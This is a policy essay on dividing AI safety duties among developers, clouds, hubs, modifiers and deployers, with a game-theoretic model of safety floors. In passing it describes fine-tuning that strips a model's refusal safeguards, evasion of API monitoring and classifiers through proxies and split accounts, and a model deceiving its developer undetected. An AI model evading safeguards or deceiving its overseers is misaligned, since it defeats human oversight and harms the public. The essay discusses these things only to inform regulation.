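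A hub can block exact copies of a banned model by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, but any further training changes the parameters and therefore the fingerprint. Removing a model also leaves existing copies in circulation, and other hubs, including Chinese ones such as ModelScope, may still offer it. Hubs can at least label a model's origin and make a dangerous one harder for casual users to find. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that the largest hub, Hugging Face, hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The paper leaves open whether hubs need rules of their own.

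### Identifying cloud customers

In January 2021, in the last days of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for identifying the foreign customers of American cloud companies, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's executive order on AI added the training of AI models in October 2023. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) explains that the department's proposed rule of January 2024 drew on both orders. It would have worked as follows:

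1. A cloud company writes a programme for identifying its customers, which the National Law Review compares to the "know your customer" records that banks keep.
2. It finds out who ultimately owns each account. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, this includes accounts that belong to Americans. Foreign customers face further checks.
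3. It tells the Commerce Department if it knows that a foreign customer's work could result in a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a company could not escape the duty by ignoring obvious signs.
4. The department can prohibit certain foreign accounts or set conditions on them.

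The proposal seems to have stalled. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, though the 2021 order remained. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed in a March 2025 copy of its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The bill would add little if companies already had a general duty to report.

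The privacy objection is strongest against the second step. The government is interested in a small number of foreign customers, but cloud companies would have to collect ownership records from everyone, including an American who rents a server for a small website. Hackers might steal those records. A company might also have to look more closely at its customers' work to recognise a suspicious training run. Small providers would find compliance hardest. They make up most of the membership of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group that filed comments on the proposal (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024).

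A threshold would address much of this. A rule that covered only customers who rented more than a million chip-hours a year would still cover frontier training and exempt nearly everyone else. But it would be useless for catching ordinary hackers, which was the purpose of the 2021 order.

Evasion is harder to deal with. A customer can hide behind a shell company or a reseller, or use a cloud company outside the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models, then used those outputs to imitate the models' abilities. Identity checks would make evasion slower and more expensive, and catch some careless customers. They would work better against a long training run than a brief attack, because a customer who needs tens of thousands of chips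 for months has more to explain.

### The American rule on remote computing

The United States adopted a narrower rule on 19 November 2026, which is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they are barred from buying. The rule substantially narrows the Commerce Department's earlier position that remote access is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

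Under the interim rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that already served such customers has 90 days to get a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

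Under the rule, computing power is significant above a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. That many chips would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule covers far more than frontier training. The rule adds up data centres that operate as a linked whole, so a customer who rents 700 chips in each of several linked data centres is still above the threshold.

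The rule requires a licence based on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing, regardless of how the customer uses it. A Chinese hotel-booking company could need the same licence as a Chinese AI developer. This makes the rule easier to apply because nobody has to inspect the customer's work, though a data centre still has to find out who owns its customers. The rule does not cover dangerous customers from countries that are not on the list.

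The same rule formally abolished an earlier control on exporting the parameters of certain AI models, which the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce. Chip licences still impose some limits on parameters. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*, a January 2026 policy on chip sales to China bars a cloud company that receives the chips from passing on models trained on them to users not named in the licence, unless the department agrees.

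### Controlled access through an API

Developers can also restrict access to their own models. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. The company said wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

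Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. *Behold Mythos!* describes how separate programs called classifiers check each request for signs that it concerns cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, or copying the model's abilities. If a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 either refuses it or passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and tells the user it has done so. Anthropic released Mythos 5 at the same time with fewer of these precautions and did not intend it for general use.

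Anthropic said early data showed that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions never needed the weaker model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). The classifiers could still flag many honest users by mistake. Suppose they intervene in 5% of a million sessions, including all 100 that belong to real attackers. Honest users would then account for 99.8% of the 50,000 affected sessions. Sending these users to a weaker model is therefore much better than closing their accounts, and a law requiring developers to report every flagged user to the police would be a bad idea.

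Honest security researchers bear much of the burden, since their work looks most like an attacker's. A later classifier made this worse, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic also keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use these models, which makes misuse easier to detect, but some customers will have good reason not to want their data stored.

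Restricting a model to selected organisations prevents nearly everyone else from using it, unless someone steals it or misuses an approved account. Classifiers let many more people benefit, but attackers may get round them. Neither measure affects what the developer does with the model internally.

Controlled access also loses much of its value when another developer publishes a similar model. In September 2026, five months after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview.

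No law required Anthropic to do any of this, and the company could stop at any time. It also chose which organisations received Mythos Preview, whereas an electric utility had to serve everyone in its territory. If controlled access becomes normal for the best models, legislators should probably require developers to publish their selection criteria and let rejected customers appeal, especially where a developer competes with its customers.

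### How modification changes a model

A downstream modifier is a firm or person who alters a model someone else trained. It can improve the model's abilities by fine-tuning it on specialised data, connecting it to tools such as a web browser, or writing software that lets several copies work together. In a 2023 study cited by Williams and colleagues, Tom Davidson and others measured such improvements by how much extra training computation would have produced the same result. Most of the improvements they examined were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

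Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations, and a modifier then improves it as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. The model would then perform, at least on the tasks measured, like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, even though the modifier might have used less than 3 × 10^22 operations.

Firms that modify models can also weaken their safeguards, sometimes by accident. Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can partly undo this. Researchers found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could make models less safe, so a firm could weaken a model's safeguards without knowing it. Others fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to follow harmful instructions, despite checks on both the training data and the model's answers, so a firm might also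 weaken safeguards deliberately without the developer noticing.

Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm at the time they wrote, partly because it is hard to prove that modifying a model caused it.

### Who should answer for modifications

Williams and colleagues consider three options, which governments can combine. The first is to regulate modifiers directly, for example by making them test the altered model and report incidents. This lets a regulator act against the party that created the risk. But there are thousands of modifiers, many of them small. A modifier that works through an API may also not have enough access to find or fix a problem.

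Governments could instead require the original developer to reduce the risk, for example by testing how easily someone can remove the safeguards, checking who its customers are, or monitoring fine-tuning. Regulators would have far fewer companies to supervise. However, a developer cannot foresee every modification, and it might respond by prohibiting useful ones, much as AT&T once prohibited harmless telephone attachments. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do the training that the law forbids it to do itself, unless the law treats the two as one company.

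The lightest option is to publish voluntary guidance and rely on liability. It costs little and avoids regulating risks that never materialise, but a victim might struggle to prove which company was careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and including modification risks in any rules on original developers. Governments should then watch for harm and regulate some modifiers if those measures prove insufficient. They suggest covering a modifier only if the original model is already regulated and at least one of two further conditions holds:

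- The modifier knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards.
- It has other reasons to think the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer or a large improvement in dangerous abilities.

A modifier covered by these rules would register with a regulator. It would then have to show that its changes did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level, or that it had dealt with the added risk, for instance by running the model only in a restricted environment.

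This is a sensible test for companies that sell products, and it would leave most fine-tuning alone. Criminals will not register, but if registration were a legal duty, prosecutors could charge them for failing to register without having to prove that a particular attack succeeded.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU uses a simpler test. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Even then, it has to document only its own changes and any new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the AI Act.

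If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original training took, it can use a substitute figure, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model with systemic risk, that figure is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Very few modifiers will ever use a third of the computation that went into training the original model. To reach that threshold with Llama 3.1, a company would have to train it on about 5.2 trillion more tokens. DeepSeek spent $294,000 turning V3 into R1, which at $2 per chip-hour would buy only about 6% of the computation used to train V3. Another company doing the same work would have produced one of the best reasoning models of its time without becoming responsible for it under the guidelines.

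The rule is even less suited to the removal of safeguards. Spending $3,000 on computing would buy about 2 × 10^21 operations, and the threshold for Llama 3.1 is almost 6,000 times higher. The rule protects ordinary fine-tuning from heavy duties, as the Commission intended, but the amount of computing used is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Williams and colleagues' test is better in this respect because it would cover anyone who knowingly disables safeguards, however little computing they used.

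### Foreign open-weight models

American companies already depend on models whose developers are largely beyond the reach of American law. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), an article in The Record, describes the House chairmen's findings about Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, all of which used Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen found that start-ups and large companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective.

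Airbnb handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day with its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which it runs on computers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so there was no sale to block, and Alibaba did not need to know that Airbnb was using its models.

Restricting a producer may achieve little. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits what American companies can export to it, but the list does not stop anyone from downloading its models. The American standards agency NIST called Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks released so far.

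The effect of each measure depends on whether the user is a company that obeys the law or an attacker who doesn't:

| Measure | Law-abiding American company | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on the foreign developer | Little effect if the developer ignores them | Little effect |
| Limits on chips and remote computing | May delay the next model, but not this one | Same |
| Removal from American hubs | Makes the model less convenient to obtain | Other copies remain |
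| Duties on cloud hosts | Effective where the host supplies the model | Avoidable with private machines |
| Duties on modifiers | Testing and documentation before sale | An additional criminal charge at most |
| Guidance and liability | A reason to be careful | Almost none |
| Bans on particular uses | Effective if the company knows which model it has | None |

The House committees made 12 recommendations, several of which would apply to American users. The committees would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Enforcing the bans requires such a list, because a company can download a model, alter it, rename it and sell it to another company that doesn't know where it came from. Each firm in the chain would have to pass on the information, and one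 false entry would mislead every firm after it.

A model's country of origin is also a crude measure of its danger. An older Qwen model that summarises customer complaints on an American server poses a different problem from a Zhipu model that can write cyberattack tools. The committees have reason to worry even about the Qwen model, since it might contain hidden weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. That may justify keeping it out of a power station's control room, but it is a weaker reason to bar it from handling holiday bookings. Replacing cheap models everywhere would raise costs for many businesses, including the small ones that gain most from them.

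Another option is an American open-weight initiative, which the chairmen recommend. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A good American alternative would reduce dependence on Chinese developers, some of which now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. People could still strip the safeguards from an American model, so it would not reduce misuse.

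Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to put the main defences where attacks arrive still holds against attackers. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A cloud company or hub might have made the attack less convenient, but the banks were better placed to limit what the intruder could reach.

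## Dividing duties between developers and deployers

A safety rule for companies that build products on an AI model can make those products less safe, because the model's developer may respond by doing less safety work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) derive this result in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* from a mathematical model of two companies that share the work and the revenue. In the same model, suitable rules for both companies make the product safer and leave both better off. But the model omits malicious users and accidents inside the developer, so it is only a partial guide to who should have which duty.

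### A game between a producer and a specialist

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer gives the example of a company whose software summarises doctors' clinical notes. The company starts with a general model from a large developer, which has already decided how much to spend on training, testing and safeguards. The software company then decides how much to spend on clinical validation, human review and error monitoring.

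The game has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the producer (the developer), the specialist (the software company), or both.
2. The producer brings the technology to a safety level x.
3. The specialist raises it to a final level y.
4. They sell the product and share the revenue. If either company refuses to take part, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, the companies choose only how safe to make the product:

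Producer's earnings = s·r·y − c·x²

Specialist's earnings = (1 − s)·r·y − d·(y − x)²

Here s is the producer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, and c and d set the cost of safety work. Because costs rise with the square of the effort, the second half-unit of safety costs three times as much as the first.

Suppose r, c and d are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, because beyond that point more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The producer supplies 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

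Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current 0.50. The producer can now contribute nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The specialist spends 0.2401, receives 0.245 and keeps 0.0049, which is still better than leaving the market. The producer receives 0.245 and spends nothing. Because the producer has cut its contribution by 0.25 and the specialist has added only 0.24, final safety falls to 0.49.

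The producer had no reason to do this before the rule. If it had supplied nothing, the specialist would have added only 0.25, and the producer would have earned 0.125.

In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety. A producer that supplies nothing earns half the floor, which exceeds its original 0.1875 once the floor is above 0.375. Safety falls most just above that point, and a floor of 0.38 reduces it by 24%. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 guarantees a safer product than the market would have supplied.

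| Floor | Producer supplies | Specialist adds | Final safety | Producer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 on the specialist | 0.293 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the producer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 on the producer and 1 on the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

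Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, reported on the version of the study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026 and wrote that true safety requires strict regulation that targets developers. This example supports a narrower claim, because a strict floor on the specialist alone also raises safety to 1. But the producer then takes all the profit and supplies just enough to keep the specialist in the market, so any further cost would drive the specialist out.

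### Regulation as a commitment device

With floors of 0.5 on the producer and 1 on the specialist, both companies earn more than they did without regulation, but they need a regulator to make them meet those floors.

Suppose the producer and the specialist simply promise each other that each will contribute 0.5. Once the producer has done its part, the specialist does better by adding only 0.25, because it then earns 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The producer earns 0.125, less than it would have earned with no promise. Expecting this, the producer breaks its promise first. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each pursue their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

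Regulation can solve the problem by acting as a commitment device, which makes a promise believable by removing the option to break it. Each company in the example would pay up to 0.0625 for such a rule. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation. A contract might also work if a court could tell whether each side had done the promised work, but a regulator would have the same difficulty measuring it.

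If the minimum safety level is set above 2, no division of the work lets both companies cover their costs, so the product disappears. Less strict rules can still reduce the developer's sales. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), expect compliance costs to deter some businesses from using AI, which would burden model development even if the rules applied only to users.

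### The theorems and their limits

Laufer and colleagues prove that in the one-attribute game, whenever both companies receive some of the revenue, there is a floor on the specialist, set below the unregulated safety level, that makes the product less safe. The range of harmful floors widens as the producer's share grows. In the example, the range is 0.45 to 0.5 if the producer gets 20% of the revenue, and about 0.30 to 0.5 if the producer gets 80%.

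A second theorem shows that regulating both companies can make the product safer and increase both companies' earnings. This happens when the regulator sets the producer's floor slightly above its unregulated contribution and raises the required final safety by twice that difference.

Bargaining does not always prevent backfiring. In one calculation, the companies learn of the 0.49 floor and then choose the revenue split that maximises their combined earnings. The producer takes about 88% of the revenue and supplies 0.245, the specialist earns nothing, and final safety is still 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies chose both performance and safety. Some floors backfired under each of the three bargaining methods they tried.

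In a revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues extend the theorems to these two-attribute games. Suppose a company's costs are a·p² + 2k·p·q + b·q², where p is its work on performance and q its work on safety. The number k is positive if each kind of work makes the other more expensive and negative if it makes the other cheaper. If performance brings in m per unit and safety brings in n, some floor backfires whenever k is smaller than each of √(ab), an/m and bm/n for both companies. Under this condition, both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation. The theorem on mutual benefit also requires that k not be too far below zero.

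This condition limits the result to markets in which customers already pay for some safety. If the companies would invest nothing in safety without regulation, a floor could not reduce their investment. A hospital will pay for accurate summaries of its patients' notes, but a developer's customers may pay little to protect strangers from cyberattacks. Backfiring is therefore less of a worry for harms to outsiders, which companies tend to neglect most without regulation.

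In the model, safety is a single number, so the specialist can make up for any work the producer leaves undone. If a product were instead only as safe as the weaker of the two contributions, a producer that contributed nothing would leave the specialist unable to comply, and both would earn nothing. With the same costs and revenues as before, a weak floor would then have no effect. Real precautions are probably a mixture of these two cases. Human review can catch many of the facts an AI model invents, but a software company cannot easily repair a vulnerability hidden in the AI model's parameters.

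The game makes other important simplifications. It assumes that the regulator observes compliance perfectly, whereas real companies can exaggerate what they have done, and that nobody misuses the product. It also assumes that a model that never reaches a specialist earns nothing and harms nobody, so it leaves out models that cause damage inside the developer.

The theorems also include only one producer. If specialists could choose among several, they would have a strong reason to leave one that reduced their earnings from 0.1875 to 0.0049. Competition might therefore prevent some backfiring, but it has its own dangers. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn's separate model of firms racing to develop more advanced AI.

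The backfiring result comes from algebra and simulation, so it needs testing against the behaviour of real companies. A good test needs a rule that applies only to application builders and covers enough of a developer's market to influence its decisions. A hiring law in one city is probably too small, because the developer sells the same model everywhere. Researchers could compare the safety of the underlying model, the builders' own safety work and the error rate of the finished products before and after the rule. If the rule backfired, the model would be less safe, the builders would do more safety work and the products would still have more errors. Showing that developers did less would not be enough, since the builders might have made up the difference. Comparing countries with weak and strict rules would be especially informative, because in theory a weak rule can be worse than either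 a strict one or none.

### The least-cost avoider

Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that liability for AI might start with the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost. They look to developers and deployers, who can build safeguards, for unpredictable failures such as invented facts, and to the user for deliberate misuse. For material that is harmful in any context, they suggest joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any responsible party and leaves the parties to divide the cost among themselves.

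The principle works well when one company's precaution is enough. Suppose an error in a clinical summary would cause a $100 loss, and the developer could prevent it for $30 or the software company for $40. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to spend the $30.

But suppose doctors at the software company could catch the error for $20 only if the developer first spent $10 to find and report the model's common mistakes. Both precautions are needed to prevent the $100 loss, at a total cost of $30, so there is no single least-cost avoider.

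If the software company is liable for the whole loss, the developer has no direct reason to spend $10. One large customer might pay for the report, but thousands of small ones would struggle to organise this because each would prefer the others to pay. Splitting the loss equally may not work either. Each company would act if it expected the other to, because it would save $50. But if each expected the other to do nothing, neither would act, because its own spending would be wasted. If a rule requires the developer to report known failures, the software company can expect the report, and liability gives it a reason to use it.

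Dividing the safety work can be cheapest even when one company could do all of it. In Laufer and colleagues' game, one company supplying a whole unit of safety would spend 1, while two companies supplying half each would spend a total of 0.5. If several specialists use the same model, more of the work should move to the producer, because the producer does that work only once. With nine specialists, the cheapest way to bring every product to a safety level of 1 is for the producer to supply 0.9 and each specialist 0.1. This costs 0.9 in total, compared with 2.5 if everyone supplied half.

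This calculation assumes that all nine specialists need the same kind of safety. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that upstream measures are blunter, because upstream companies know less about how people will use the technology. By contrast, a platform can stop people using its AI tools for political advertisements without restricting other political speech. But the companies that would have to monitor individual uses may lack the money or the motive to do so.

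The claim about bluntness applies best to chips, cloud computing and data, which Curl and Rozenshtein call "upstream". They group model developers with downstream actors. A developer that runs its own API can refuse one request and answer the next, so it can be much more precise than a chip maker.

### Six questions for placing a duty

The economic and legal arguments suggest six questions to ask about each hazard:

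1. Where does the hazard arise?
2. Who can detect it?
3. Who can change it?
4. How many parties would have to comply?
5. Could anyone reverse the harm?
6. Can a regulator or court reach the responsible party?

The party that can detect a problem may be unable to correct it, in which case the law should require it to tell someone who can. Correcting a problem may also depend on ordinary software rather than on the model. In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, gives the example of a coding agent. Its model can generate a database command, but the permissions people have given the agent determine whether the command can run. Buytaert therefore wants separate duties for those who train, distribute, deploy and misuse models. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers pass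 a test and bars can lose their licences.

Having few companies to supervise does not help if none of them controls the hazard. When harm would be irreversible, the duty has to apply before the harm occurs. Curl and Rozenshtein add that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, so money spent on detecting violations may achieve more than larger fines. They warn that an unenforceable rule may be worse than no rule, because it can burden honest companies and create a false impression of oversight.

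After answering the six questions, a legislator should ask how other companies will respond to the duty. Laufer argues that people who search for the single best-placed party overlook those responses. The table applies the six questions to the four test cases.

| Question | Biased hiring tool | Cyberattack | Model used only by its developer | Altered foreign open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
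| Where does the hazard arise? | The model, the vendor's tool or the employer's settings | The model's abilities and the user's intentions | Training, and the access the developer allows | Training abroad, or the later changes |
| Who can detect it? | Mainly the vendor | The company running the API, and the target | The developer | The firm that altered the model, in part |
| Who can change it? | Whichever firm caused it | The developer, the API company and the target | The developer | The firm that altered the model, in part |
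| How many must comply? | Many employers but fewer vendors | Few API companies but many targets | Very few developers | Many firms |
| Is the harm reversible? | Partly | Often not | Possibly not | The firm can withdraw its product, but nobody can recall the model |
| Can the law reach them? | Usually | The companies, but often not the attacker | Yes, if the developer is domestic | The domestic firm, but hardly the developer |

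### The hiring tool

The vendor of a hiring tool should have the main duty to test it for discrimination, because the vendor can combine results from many customers. Suppose an employer has 20 male and 20 female applicants, and the tool accepts six men and four women. The difference could easily be due to chance. If the vendor finds the same rates across 100 such employers, the tool has accepted 600 of 2,000 men and 400 of 2,000 women, and chance becomes a very unlikely explanation. Employers would have to send the vendor their results for this to work.

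Employers should also have to choose lawful settings, tell applicants about the tool and let a person reconsider rejections. At the production level, the developer should have to disclose biases it has found in the model and announce important changes so the vendor can repeat its tests. A company that only hosts the model cannot see who gets hired, so it needs no special duty at the network level.

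The law also needs a specific and reasonably strict standard. A lenient limit on employers alone might lead vendors and developers to reduce their own checks. Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible, so legislators have to choose which one the tests use.

These duties would still miss discrimination against people whose characteristics employers do not record, such as many disabled applicants. Individual complaints and lawsuits might uncover some of these cases.

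### The cyberattack

At the production level, the developer should have to measure a model's hacking abilities before release and limit access if those abilities are dangerous. At the network level, whoever runs the API should have to look for suspicious patterns across an account's requests and suspend accounts when the evidence is strong. Only a few companies would need to monitor accounts this way.

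At the level of use, hacking is already a crime, and heavier penalties would do little to deter attackers who live abroad or expect to remain anonymous. Requiring hospitals, banks and power companies to fix known vulnerabilities would probably achieve more. Curl and Rozenshtein also recommend strengthening defences where possible.

Publishing a model's parameters needs separate treatment because the developer cannot undo it. Buytaert would let a government block publication only if the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and the block would meaningfully reduce the danger. He does not count ordinary fraud or abuse as catastrophic. Under his test, a government would have little reason to block a domestic model if people could already download an equally capable foreign one.

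API companies would still have no control over an attacker who runs a downloaded model. An attacker could also split the work among several API companies so that none saw the whole pattern. Sharing information about suspended accounts would make this harder, but would require strict limits to protect innocent customers.

### The model used only by its developer

When a model has no outside deployer, nearly all the duties belong at the production level, because a duty at the level of use would have no one to apply to. The developer should have to test the model before connecting it to important systems, limit what it can access, keep records of its actions and be able to shut it down. A cloud company that supplies the machines could be required to preserve records and cut off access in an emergency, but it could not be expected to notice a problem itself.

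Liability to outside victims is a useful addition to these duties but a poor substitute for them. The damage might exceed what the company could pay, and the victims might never discover whose model harmed them.

Incident reports would help regulators, but the law has to define an incident carefully. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the EU's reporting duty for developers, which uses a definition that focuses on AI systems rather than models. LawAI gives an example that would go unreported because it caused no physical damage. The European Commission tries to narrow the gap by interpreting the definition to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. A model that deceived its developer without breaching anything might still fall outside the definition, and the Act generally exempts purely internal models.

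A gap remains when the developer does not notice a failure or decides to hide it. Audits and whistleblower protections would reduce this gap, but an auditor may also miss a model's deception.

### The foreign open-weight model

A domestic firm that alters a foreign model and sells it should take on most of the duties that the foreign developer is likely to ignore. It should have to test the finished product, disclose which model it used, warn customers about known weaknesses, and correct or withdraw the product if it proves dangerous. European law on defective products already treats importers in a similar way. Model hubs and hosts should have to keep accurate records of each model's origin and check that nobody has tampered with the files. Businesses that buy the product should have to use it within its stated limits.

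Although these duties fall mainly on the firm that adapts the model, the backfiring theorem does not apply when the developer gives its model away, because the theorem covers only cases where both companies get a share of the firm's revenue. In the game, a developer with no share does no safety work with or without regulation, so a weak floor cannot make it do less. Real developers may still do some safety work to protect their reputations. If they charge large customers for licences, as some Chinese developers now do, they get a share of the revenue again and the risk of backfiring returns.

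The domestic firm's tests could still miss weaknesses hidden in the original model. These duties also would not affect someone who downloads the model for private use and sells nothing.
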